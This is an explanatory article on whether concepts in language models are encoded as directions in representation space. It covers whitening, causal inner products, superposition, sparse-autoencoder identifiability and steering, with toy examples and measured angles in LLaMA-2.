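# Concept directions in language models, and whether independent component analysis can identify them

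## Representation spaces, directions and the meaning of identifiability

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes from them how likely each possible next word is. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number. The vectors a model computes along the way are its activations, and the space they lie in is its representation space. More than a decade ago, researchers noticed that differences between word vectors can correspond to differences in meaning. For example, the step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" is roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Findings like this led to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts, such as grammatical number or the language of a text, as directions in representation space.

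People measure how far an activation points along a concept direction, such as "deception", to flag suspect answers. They also add or subtract the direction from the activations to steer the model's output. Both uses assume that the direction reflects the concept rather than the choice of example texts or algorithm. If concepts are directions, it remains to be shown whether they can be found from activations alone, and whether two analysts working independently would find the same ones.

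### From text to next-token probabilities

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, a design that keeps one running vector at each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts take the stream as input and add their output to it. The stream after layer ℓ is therefore a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out (leaving aside a rescaling step) as

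h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k=1…ℓ} (attention output_k + MLP output_k),

where h_0 is the vector that the model looks up for the token at the start. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special standing: an engineer could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. There is no reason, then, to expect a concept to sit on coordinate 17. Anyone who wants to find it has to search among all directions.

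At the last position, the top of the stack yields the context vector, a single vector for the whole text so far. The model also stores a token vector for each possible next token. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the context vector of text x and γ(y) for the token vector of token y. The score of a token is the inner product of the two, which means multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

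P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)).

In a toy model with two dimensions and three tokens, suppose the context vector is (2, 1) and the token vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and 3, their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 20.1, and the probabilities are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

Much of the research deals with differences between vectors because how strongly the model prefers one word to another depends only on the context vector and the difference between the two words' vectors. The total in the formula cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the log of the ratio of the probability of "queen" to that of "king" is λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

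### Angles, covariance and whitening

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Most claims about concept directions are claims about cosines, which depend on the choice of coordinates.

Suppose a cloud of data points has two uncorrelated coordinates, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, so the angle between them is about 11 degrees. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 makes both coordinates vary equally. The vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

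This rescaling is the simplest case of whitening, a linear change of coordinates that makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance one. The general method uses the covariance matrix Σ, whose entries are the covariances of each pair of coordinates (the average product of their deviations from their means), with the variances on the diagonal. Multiplying the centred data by Σ^(−1/2) whitens them. There are other ways to whiten the same data, because white data stay white under any rotation.

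A language model's training does not rule out changes of coordinates that leave its output probabilities the same. In the toy model, stretching the first coordinate of every token vector by a factor of 10 and shrinking the first coordinate of the context vector by the same factor turns the third token vector into (10, 1) and the context vector into (0.2, 1), and their score is still 3. Park and colleagues point out that any invertible linear map of the token vectors preserves every probability if the context vectors undergo the compensating map, but such maps generally change the angles between vectors. They whiten the token vectors, using the covariance over the whole vocabulary, because they think concepts that can vary separately should be perpendicular.

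### What chance alone produces

Nearly perpendicular vectors for gender and language are only weak evidence that the model represents the two concepts separately, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular too.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. If we rotate two random unit vectors in d dimensions together until the first lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates this for d = 384 and gets 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees either side of perpendicular. For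 d = 4,096, a common width for models of about eight billion parameters, the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.016, which is less than one degree.

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derived the distributions of both the typical and the most extreme angles among many random vectors. Even the most extreme pairs are close to perpendicular. A thousand random directions in 4,096 dimensions form about half a million pairs, and the largest cosine among them is only about 0.07. So a cosine of 0.02 between two different concepts is not evidence of anything. Two estimates of the same concept with a cosine of 0.3 may seem to agree poorly, since the angle between them is over 70 degrees, but that cosine is about nineteen standard deviations above the mean for random directions.

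The baseline assumes that directions spread evenly over all the dimensions, but real ones may not. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for 1,036 concepts in Qwen3-8B, an open model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The vectors occupied only about ten dimensions by a standard measure of effective dimension. That implies a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.31 between concepts, roughly twenty times the figure for random directions. Some of this similarity probably comes from the choice of concepts, which were all contrasts relevant to AI safety, many of them variations on good versus bad conduct.

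### More directions than dimensions

A space of n dimensions can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network could use these nearly perpendicular directions to encode more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so each active feature also registers faintly on its neighbours. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues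 stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, since neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts can arise in other ways.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for undoing superposition. An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts an activation into a much longer list of values, nearly all zero. Using these values as weights, the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few nonzero values. Each dictionary direction is a candidate concept direction, and nobody has to name the concept beforehand.

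### When observations fix an answer

Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. The sum does not identify the numbers, because they could be 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or −90 and 100, and hearing the sum again doesn't narrow the possibilities. If we also know that their product is 21, they must be 3 and 7, though we still don't know which came first.

A quantity is identifiable when the available observations and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely, up to harmless changes such as order, sign and scale. For SAEs, Barez and colleagues suppose that each activation is a sparse combination of directions from some true dictionary, plus noise. They call the dictionary identifiable if training recovers both it and the coefficients, up to reordering and rescaling. The assumptions rule out other solutions, as the product did for the two numbers. Principal component analysis and independent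 component analysis, two older ways of choosing axes from data, differ mainly in what they assume.

Three questions about a concept direction are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model encodes the concept along a single direction. The second is whether a given method, applied to a given sample, recovers that direction. The third is whether another direction would explain the observations equally well.

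Success at classification settles none of them. Scherbakov and colleagues had language models write 1,000 stories that express each concept and 1,000 that express its opposite, and took the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. Vectors made from just eight stories a side sorted new stories well, with median scores of 0.81 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet two such vectors made from separate batches had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. At 128 stories a side the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and vectors from two halves of the full set had a cosine of at least 0.994. With enough stories from the same source, two analysts would find nearly the same direction.

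Estimates of a direction from separate sets of texts may not agree when the sets are smaller. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, compared pleased and annoyed messages in three languages and four models, estimating each direction from about thirty pairs. Directions from separate halves of the topics agreed at 0.74 to 0.87 in English but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. In the model with the lowest Yoruba figure, a classifier still labelled 62.5% of messages correctly. More text might well close the gap, as it did for the stories. Estimates can also agree closely on the wrong direction. In one model's second layer, two Yoruba estimates agreed at 0.94, but their shared direction was almost exactly the one for sentence length.

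The direction found for a concept can also depend on the source of the texts used to compute it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports an experiment in which two language models wrote contrasting texts for six concepts from identical prompts. For the concept of repetition, the two resulting directions had opposite signs, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. Scherbakov and colleagues found better agreement between generators, since vectors computed from one generator's stories sorted the other's almost perfectly. Their stories span ten genres and five languages, and that variety may average out features peculiar to one generator. However, vectors can sort well across generators even if the two directions differ.

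These examples don't show whether the observations determine the direction, because the analysts in each case had different texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 dictionary directions on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's behaviour doesn't determine a steering vector either, because many geometrically distinct vectors have the same effect on the model's output.

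Disagreement between seeds has two possible causes, which call for different remedies. The first is that the right dictionary is unique and SAEs fail to find it. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) lean toward this explanation in *From superposition to sparse codes*. Compressed sensing theory guarantees that a sparse code can be recovered with a known dictionary if the number of dimensions exceeds roughly K log(N/K), where N is the number of features and K is the number active at once. Ignoring constants, 4,096 dimensions would allow about 500 active features out of a million. An SAE's simple encoder provably recovers sparse codes less well than the theory permits.

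The other possible cause is that several dictionaries fit the data equally well. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small older model. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The average feature recurred in about three quarters of the runs. A separate group of features almost never recurred, yet together their directions spanned much the same subspace each time. As in the example of the two numbers, the data determine the total but not how it is split. Where this is the cause, a better optimiser will not make two analysts agree, and they would need a further assumption or a different kind of observation.

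## What it means for a concept to be a direction

Researchers have used the term "concept direction" in at least three senses, and a direction that qualifies in one sense may not qualify in the others. Whether two analysts should find the same concept direction therefore depends on which sense they mean.

### From word analogies to a hypothesis

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen" in the word vectors of recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model. As a result, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

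The arithmetic was less reliable than its best-known example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, correctly answered 75% of analogy questions ("a is to b as c is to what?") but less than 30% of a larger set of questions. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common only after the 2022 work on superposition by Elhage, Hume and colleagues. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

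Park and colleagues distinguish three things people have meant by calling a concept a direction. The first, an old observation about words, is that the difference vectors of all counterfactual pairs for the concept are parallel. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, meaning a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates predicts whether, say, the output will be in French. The third is that adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

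There is no obvious reason for these to coincide. A probe could recognise French text by a topic that is common in French texts, and adding the probe's weights to an activation might then change the topic as well as the language. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk about this work, Veitch (2023) said he soon gave up trying to decide whether the hypothesis was true and tried to understand what it meant.

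### Concepts as things that can change alone

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor that someone could change in isolation, such as the language of a sentence or the sex of the person it describes. Formally, it is a variable W that depends on the text so far and influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two values and order them, so that male⇒female and female⇒male have opposite signs. They also assume that the next word reveals the value, as "king" reveals male and "queen" reveals female. A list of counterfactual pairs, such as (king, queen) and (actor, actress), then specifies the concept completely. A concept fits this definition if people can articulate it, even if the model itself has no such concept.

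Two concepts are causally separable if their values can occur in every combination. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word can't change from English into both French and Russian at once.

### Reading directions and writing directions

A concept has a direction γ_W among the token vectors if the difference vector of every counterfactual pair is a positive multiple of it:

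γ(queen) − γ(king) = α γ_W, with α > 0.

The multiple α may differ from pair to pair, but the direction may not. Real pairs satisfy this only approximately.

The link to probing follows at once from the earlier formula for the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·γ_W.

The inner product of the context vector with γ_W therefore measures how likely the model is to produce the female word rather than the male one, for any pair. This makes γ_W a reading direction, a vector that measures the concept. Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2, an open model with seven billion parameters. They computed a French⇒Spanish direction from 35 pairs of words and took its inner product with the context vectors of random Wikipedia passages. The inner products were negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones, as the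 theorem predicts. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages.

A probe trained on labelled text can differ from γ_W because it will also use anything that correlates with the concept in that text. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu et al., 2023) gives an example with two axes, one for grammatical number and one for the choice of verb. In its imaginary language, the verb "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Number can therefore still be inferred from the verb after the number axis is flattened, although flattening it should remove all information about number. A method that deletes directions until no such information remains would have to delete the verb axis too. The paper's solution is to measure the information in each part of the space as if the two parts varied independently.

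Steering requires a direction among the context vectors. Park and colleagues consider pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Changing "He" to "She" makes a female next word more likely. Among words of the same gender, it should not change the relative probability of French and English words, or of capitalized and lower-case words. If the difference between the two context vectors points the same way for every such pair, that direction is λ_W, the concept's direction among context vectors.

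The two directions are related. Moving along λ_W has to change the log ratio of a gender pair and leave the log ratio of a language pair alone, and each of those changes is an inner product with a difference vector. So

λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z that is separable from W.

λ_W therefore works for steering. If we add cλ_W to the context vector, the log ratio of a pair that differs only in Z becomes α(λ(x) + cλ_W)·γ_Z. The term containing λ_W is zero, so this log ratio doesn't change, while the log ratios of gender pairs rise in proportion to c. This makes λ_W a writing direction, a vector we add to raise the concept's value.

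A toy model with two dimensions and four tokens illustrates the reading and writing directions. In this model, "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (0, 1) and "reine" at (1, 1). Both gender pairs differ by (1, 0), which is the reading direction for male⇒female, and both language pairs differ by (0, 1). The writing direction for gender must have a positive inner product with (1, 0) and a zero inner product with (0, 1), so it is also (1, 0). If the context vector is (−1, −2), the model gives 27% of the probability to female words and 12% to French words. Adding twice the writing direction changes the context vector to (1, −2), which raises the probability of female words to 73% and leaves that of French words at 12%.

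### Why angles need a chosen inner product

In this toy model the reading and writing directions for gender coincide, and gender is perpendicular to language. Both facts depend on the coordinates. Multiply every token vector by the matrix

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],

which adds a vector's second coordinate to its first. Multiply every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, which subtracts the first coordinate from the second. The two changes cancel in every score:

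(A^(−T)λ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA^(−1)Aγ = λ·γ.

The probabilities are unchanged, but the tokens now lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The direction for gender is still (1, 0), but the direction for language has changed from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The cosine between them has risen from 0 to 0.71, which is an angle of 45 degrees.

The two gender differences remain parallel, because linear maps keep parallel vectors parallel. But if two vectors are not parallel, an invertible matrix can give them any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. Since training does not determine the choice of coordinates, Park and colleagues see no obvious reason to expect ordinary cosines between concepts to be meaningful.

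The reading and writing directions have also come apart. The writing direction for gender must now have a zero inner product with (1, 1), so it is (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the reading direction. Someone who steers with the reading direction by mistake gets the right gender and an unwanted change of language:

| Toy model in the new coordinates | king | queen | roi | reine | French in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
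| Before steering | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 12% |
| Twice the writing direction added | 24% | 64% | 3% | 9% | 12% |
| Twice the reading direction added | 13% | 37% | 13% | 37% | 50% |

A model can use concept directions that aren't perpendicular because the probe that reads a concept can point in a different direction from the vector that represents it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of an activation that contains "cat" and "happy" along vectors at an oblique angle. A probe can still recover "cat" without error if it is perpendicular to the vector for "happy".

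In real models too, being able to read a concept does not guarantee being able to control it. Guerner and colleagues used a one-dimensional subspace to control grammatical number in the output of two language models, but could not do the same for French grammatical gender.

### The causal inner product and its estimate

Park and colleagues turn their principle that separable concepts should be perpendicular into a definition. A causal inner product is one with

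⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for all separable W and Z,

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The ordinary inner product is the case in which M is the identity.

A causal inner product also converts a concept's reading direction γ_W into its writing direction λ_W. The vector Mγ_W meets the conditions on a writing direction, because its inner product with γ_W is positive and its inner product with every separable γ_Z is zero. If there are enough separable concepts for their directions, together with γ_W, to span the space, only one direction meets these conditions, so λ_W = Mγ_W. The writing direction can then be found from pairs of words that differ in only one concept, which are easy to find, instead of pairs of texts, which are hard to find.

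Finding M directly from its definition would require directions for thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead use an assumption about the vocabulary. If we draw a token at random and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In symbols, λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are uncorrelated when γ is the vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. We can't draw the token from running text, because French passages might mention men more often than English ones do.

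The estimate follows in a few steps. Suppose there are d mutually separable concepts, one for each dimension, and let the columns of a matrix G be their reading directions, scaled to length one under M. Because these are perpendicular under M, GᵀMG = I, and so M^(−1) = GGᵀ. The writing directions are the columns of MG. By the assumption about the vocabulary, a random token's values along them are uncorrelated, so (MG)ᵀCov(γ)(MG) is a diagonal matrix V that holds the variance of each concept. Rearranging gives

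Cov(γ) = GVGᵀ.

If every concept has variance one, V drops out, Cov(γ) equals M^(−1), and the causal inner product is

⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = γ_WᵀCov(γ)^(−1)γ_Z.

This is the same as whitening the token vectors and then taking ordinary inner products.

In the toy model's new coordinates, the four token vectors have covariance [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], whose inverse is [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]. Under the inner product defined by this inverse, the directions for gender, (1, 0), and language, (1, 1), are perpendicular again. Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse gives (4, −4), which points along the correct writing direction.

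The toy model satisfies the assumptions by construction, but a real model may not. Setting all the variances to one is a convention, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for it. The convention doesn't affect which of the d concepts are perpendicular, but it does affect other angles. In the original coordinates, the step from "king" to "reine" has a cosine of 0.71 with the gender direction. If we weight gender a hundred times as heavily as language, gender and language remain perpendicular, but that cosine becomes 0.995. So an intermediate cosine between two overlapping concepts partly reflects the convention.

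The vocabulary may also have a single token for one word of a pair but not for the other. LLaMA-2 has no single token for "princess", which it splits into "prin" and "cess". If the toy vocabulary lacked "reine" in the same way, the covariance of the other three tokens would give gender and language a cosine of 0.5.

The derivation also needs as many separable concepts as dimensions. LLaMA-2's token vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts, not all of them separable. If superposition is real and a model stores more separable concepts than it has dimensions, no inner product can make them all perpendicular, so an exact causal inner product does not exist. Critics add that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular.

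Still, the estimate worked in a practical test. Park and colleagues built a writing direction for male⇒female from word pairs alone, by multiplying the reading direction by Cov(γ)^(−1). They then added it to LLaMA-2's context vector for "Long live the". Without steering, "king" was the most likely next word. At a strength of 0.2, "queen" was first and "king" was fifth, and at 0.3 "king" was no longer in the top five. Capitalisation is separable from gender, so steering should not have changed the ratio between "Queen" and "queen", but "Queen" was ahead at 0.1 and behind at 0.2.

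Even perfect steering in this sense can disturb unrelated words, because the theorem protects ratios between probabilities and not the probabilities themselves. Suppose the original toy vocabulary also contained "friend" at (0, −0.5). Its score stays at 1 when we add the gender vector, but the scores of the female words rise, and the probability of "friend" drops from 64% to 39%. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, now argue for this reason that no flat geometry, with one inner product for the whole space, can suffice. Their alternative, dual steering, takes many small steps Δλ, each of which solves

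Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ,

where β is a probe for the concept, ε is a small number, and the covariance weights each token by its current probability. The matrix that turns a reading direction into a writing direction thus changes from one context to the next. On Gemma-3-4B, a small open language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to text, dual steering changed the target concept while disturbing other outputs less than plain addition did. The proof that it is optimal assumes a probe that captures the concept exactly, even far from its training examples, and real probes come with no such guarantee.

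All these theorems concern the last layer, where the softmax acts. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest directions in other layers. In one broad study of a 28-layer model, probing and steering for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at the 15th layer. Why the middle layers do better is an open problem, and the theorems do not prove anything about directions found there.

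### Concepts that no pair of tokens can define

The definitions also depend on having pairs of single tokens, which limits the concepts they can cover. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) gives the example "The earth is flat". The sentence is false, but no single token makes it false, and no pair of tokens differs in truthfulness the way "king" and "queen" differ in gender. Most concepts that people want to monitor for safety, such as deception, have the same problem. Some concepts have no natural opposite with which to form a counterfactual pair. Lee and colleagues mention the Golden Gate Bridge, which has a well-known direction that responds to it in one of Anthropic's Claude models.

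Nguyen and Leng also observe that a single pair of words is ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and in rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over many pairs removes much of this ambiguity, because pairs like "actor" and "actress" differ in gender but not in first letter. Averaging can't help with truthfulness, because there are no pairs to average.

Nguyen and Leng's method starts from pairs of whole prompts that contrast in the concept. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, scales the differences to the same length and adds them up. This works at any layer and for any concept that someone can illustrate with examples. However, Nguyen and Leng define a concept as a unit vector and model the differences as scattered around it, so the method assumes rather than proves that a direction exists, and will return one whether or not the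 model has it. No theorem guarantees that the result leaves other concepts alone, which depends on how well the prompts isolate the concept.

### Some concepts or all of them

Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis that features are directions. The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its representation space, and the strong version is that all or the vast majority are. Neither version implies that the directions are perpendicular, or that an activation splits neatly into independent features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists these as additional, more demanding properties, which real directions satisfy imperfectly.

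Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false. Researchers could find many directions and still learn little about features that a network might hold in some other form. Smith's main argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can act on knowledge without storing it anywhere as a separate item. A chess player probably has some picture of the board in mind, but choosing a move from the picture is as hard as choosing one from the board, so the explanation must eventually end in a process that simply produces the move. Similarly, a network could use a collection of small circuits to move knights correctly, with no direction for the rule. Proposals to make models safe by listing all their features and checking each one would therefore miss a goal that existed only in the way many parts worked together.

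Smith also doubts that a longer list of directions is always better. If a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may learn nine directions, one for each combination. All nine would look meaningful, but none would be among the six the model uses.

Other objections to the strong version come from experiments. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The best reply is that linearity doesn't require a feature to be one-dimensional. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that an earlier definition had conflated two ideas. He argued that linearity means that the vectors of features add when the features occur together, and that a feature's vector grows longer as the feature grows stronger. A circle can meet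 both conditions. Each point on it lies on a ray from the origin, so "Tuesday" still has a direction, and a probe for Tuesday still works. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can arise when a network compresses and rebuilds features that are each one-dimensional. It also reports features whose position along a line seems to encode a coordinate, such as the value of a sine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a vector's length represents the feature's strength.

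Olah's reply accounts for the circles, but not for all the evidence against the hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells, so the vector's length carries information that, under the hypothesis, its direction should carry. Redefining linearity also doesn't answer Smith's point about knowledge that is not stored as a feature at all. There is little reason to accept the strong version of the hypothesis as a general law. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

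The weak version, by contrast, can't be refuted. Lee and colleagues point out that its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that it wasn't one of the "some". They propose making the claim about one case at a time. Each claim would name the model, the layer, the concept and the set of texts, and would specify whether it means that a linear function can recover the concept or that the model uses it.

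Whether linear probes find a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy. Linear probes for black versus white pieces had reached only 62% to 75%, which had seemed to be evidence against a linear code.

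## Measured angles within and between concepts

If concepts are directions in the sense just defined, difference vectors for one concept should point roughly the same way, and difference vectors for separable concepts should be nearly perpendicular. Experiments on LLaMA-2 in 2023 and 2024 found both patterns, though chance explains much of the perpendicularity between concepts and almost none of the agreement within them. LLaMA-2 is now several generations old, but much of the later work on these angles starts from those experiments.

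### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues collected counterfactual pairs of words for 27 concepts. Ten concern verbs and words built from them, such as "accept" and "accepts". Four are pairs of languages, and the rest include male⇒female, singular⇒plural, country⇒capital and common⇒rare words. Most pairs came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a published collection of word analogies, and ChatGPT-4 generated nearly all the others. Both words had to be single tokens, which left 641 pairs, ranging from 4 for pronoun⇒possessive to 63 for singular⇒plural. Some tokens add noise because they have more than one use. The token for the French word "est" (east), for example, is also a piece of "estuary".

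The estimated direction for a concept is the average of its difference vectors. Including a pair in the average pulls the average toward it, so even four perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.5 with their average. Park and colleagues therefore recomputed the direction without the pair they were testing, then took the causal inner product of that pair's difference vector with the new direction. For comparison, they did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, which had 13 pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

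Individual pairs don't have to agree closely for this test to succeed. Suppose all the difference vectors for a concept have the same length, and any two of them have a cosine of c. Then

cosine of a new pair with the average of n pairs = c√n / √(1 + (n−1)c),

cosine between two averages of n separate pairs = nc / (1 + (n−1)c).

If the difference vectors of any two word pairs have a cosine of c = 0.1, they are 84 degrees apart. But the average of thirty such vectors has a cosine of 0.28 with the vector of a new pair, and 0.77 with the average of thirty other pairs, so two analysts who averaged separate word lists of that size would find similar directions.

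Park and colleagues then compared the 27 directions with one another in a heat map of absolute inner products. Most of the products were close to zero. The larger ones appeared in blocks of related concepts, such as the verb concepts and the language pairs. English⇒French overlapped with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but hardly at all with German⇒Spanish.

This pattern follows if each language adds its own vector to a word and the four vectors E, F, G and S are equally far apart. F − E and G − F then have a cosine of −0.5 because they share an endpoint, while F − E and S − G are perpendicular. It is harder to predict that capitalisation overlaps with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that French and Spanish capitalise words in similar ways, whereas German capitalises all nouns.

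Park and colleagues were surprised that the ordinary inner product gave similar results for LLaMA-2, though some were odd. Common⇒rare overlapped with many concepts it should be separable from, and English⇒French barely overlapped with the other language pairs. Whitening reduced the overlap for common⇒rare and increased it for English⇒French. In Gemma-2B, a newer model at the time, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but the ordinary one did not.

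### Ordinary cosines and translated sentences

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, measured ordinary cosines for the same word pairs in LLaMA-2. Difference vectors for the same concept were clearly aligned, and those for different concepts were almost perpendicular, so the pattern in this model doesn't depend on whitening. However, they averaged the cosines between individual difference vectors, which understates the overlap between concept directions. In the example with c = 0.1, if the difference vectors of two concepts have an average cosine of 0.01, the cosine between the two concepts' thirty-pair averages is about 0.08.

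They also tested whether differences between texts match differences between words. For each of four language pairs, they sampled 150 passages available in both languages from a collection of translated books, and dropped very short and very long ones. They averaged the differences between the context vectors of the two versions and compared the result with the token directions for all 27 concepts. For example, the French–Spanish text difference had a relatively high absolute cosine with the French⇒Spanish token direction. The values were nearly as high for related language concepts and low for unrelated concepts.

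Some of this follows from the model simply being good at its job. By the softmax formula, the inner product

(λ(Spanish text) − λ(French text))·(γ("música") − γ("musique"))

is the change in the log ratio of the two words' probabilities when the Spanish text replaces the French one. It is positive for any model that expects Spanish words after Spanish text, whatever the coordinates. The cosine adds information about how much of the difference between the texts lies along the language direction, and that does depend on the coordinates.

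A harder test used the Winograd Schema, a set of sentence pairs that differ in only a word or two. In one pair, a man can't lift his son because he is so "weak" in one version and so "heavy" in the other. Jiang and colleagues compared the difference between each pair's context vectors with the difference between the token vectors of the changed words, both from the same pair and from different pairs. They also looked for the sentence pairs that best matched any of the 27 concepts.

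| Winograd comparison in LLaMA-2 | Cosine | Cosine divided by the standard deviation for random directions (1/64) |
|---|---|---|
| Different sentence pairs, average | 0.011 | 0.7 |
| Different sentence pairs, highest | 0.081 | 5.2 |
| Same sentence pair, average | 0.042 | 2.7 |
| Same sentence pair, highest | 0.161 | 10.3 |
| Best match with any of the 27 concepts | 0.311 | 19.9 |

If these are absolute values, as in the translation test, random directions would average 0.012, so the average for different sentence pairs is at chance level. But their maximum of 0.081 is too high for chance, which suggests that some of the pairs are related. The average for the same sentence pair is nearly four times the average for different pairs, but it still corresponds to an angle of more than 87 degrees. Jiang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may not be one-dimensional. The best match, at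 0.311, was between male⇒female and a sentence pair that swaps "woman" for "baby". It was found by searching for the highest value, so it is weak evidence about typical pairs.

The agreement within concepts is more informative than the near-zero cosines between them, because dozens of separate word pairs would almost never point in similar directions by chance. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) argues more generally that departures from perpendicularity carry the meaning. A near-zero cosine still rules out a strong overlap, such as the one that common⇒rare had with other concepts before whitening.

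### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite and so no counterfactual pairs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) define such a concept by the set of tokens that belong to it. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every mammal word is also an animal word. Adding the animal vector to a context vector should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of mammal and bird words, or of "dog" and "cat".

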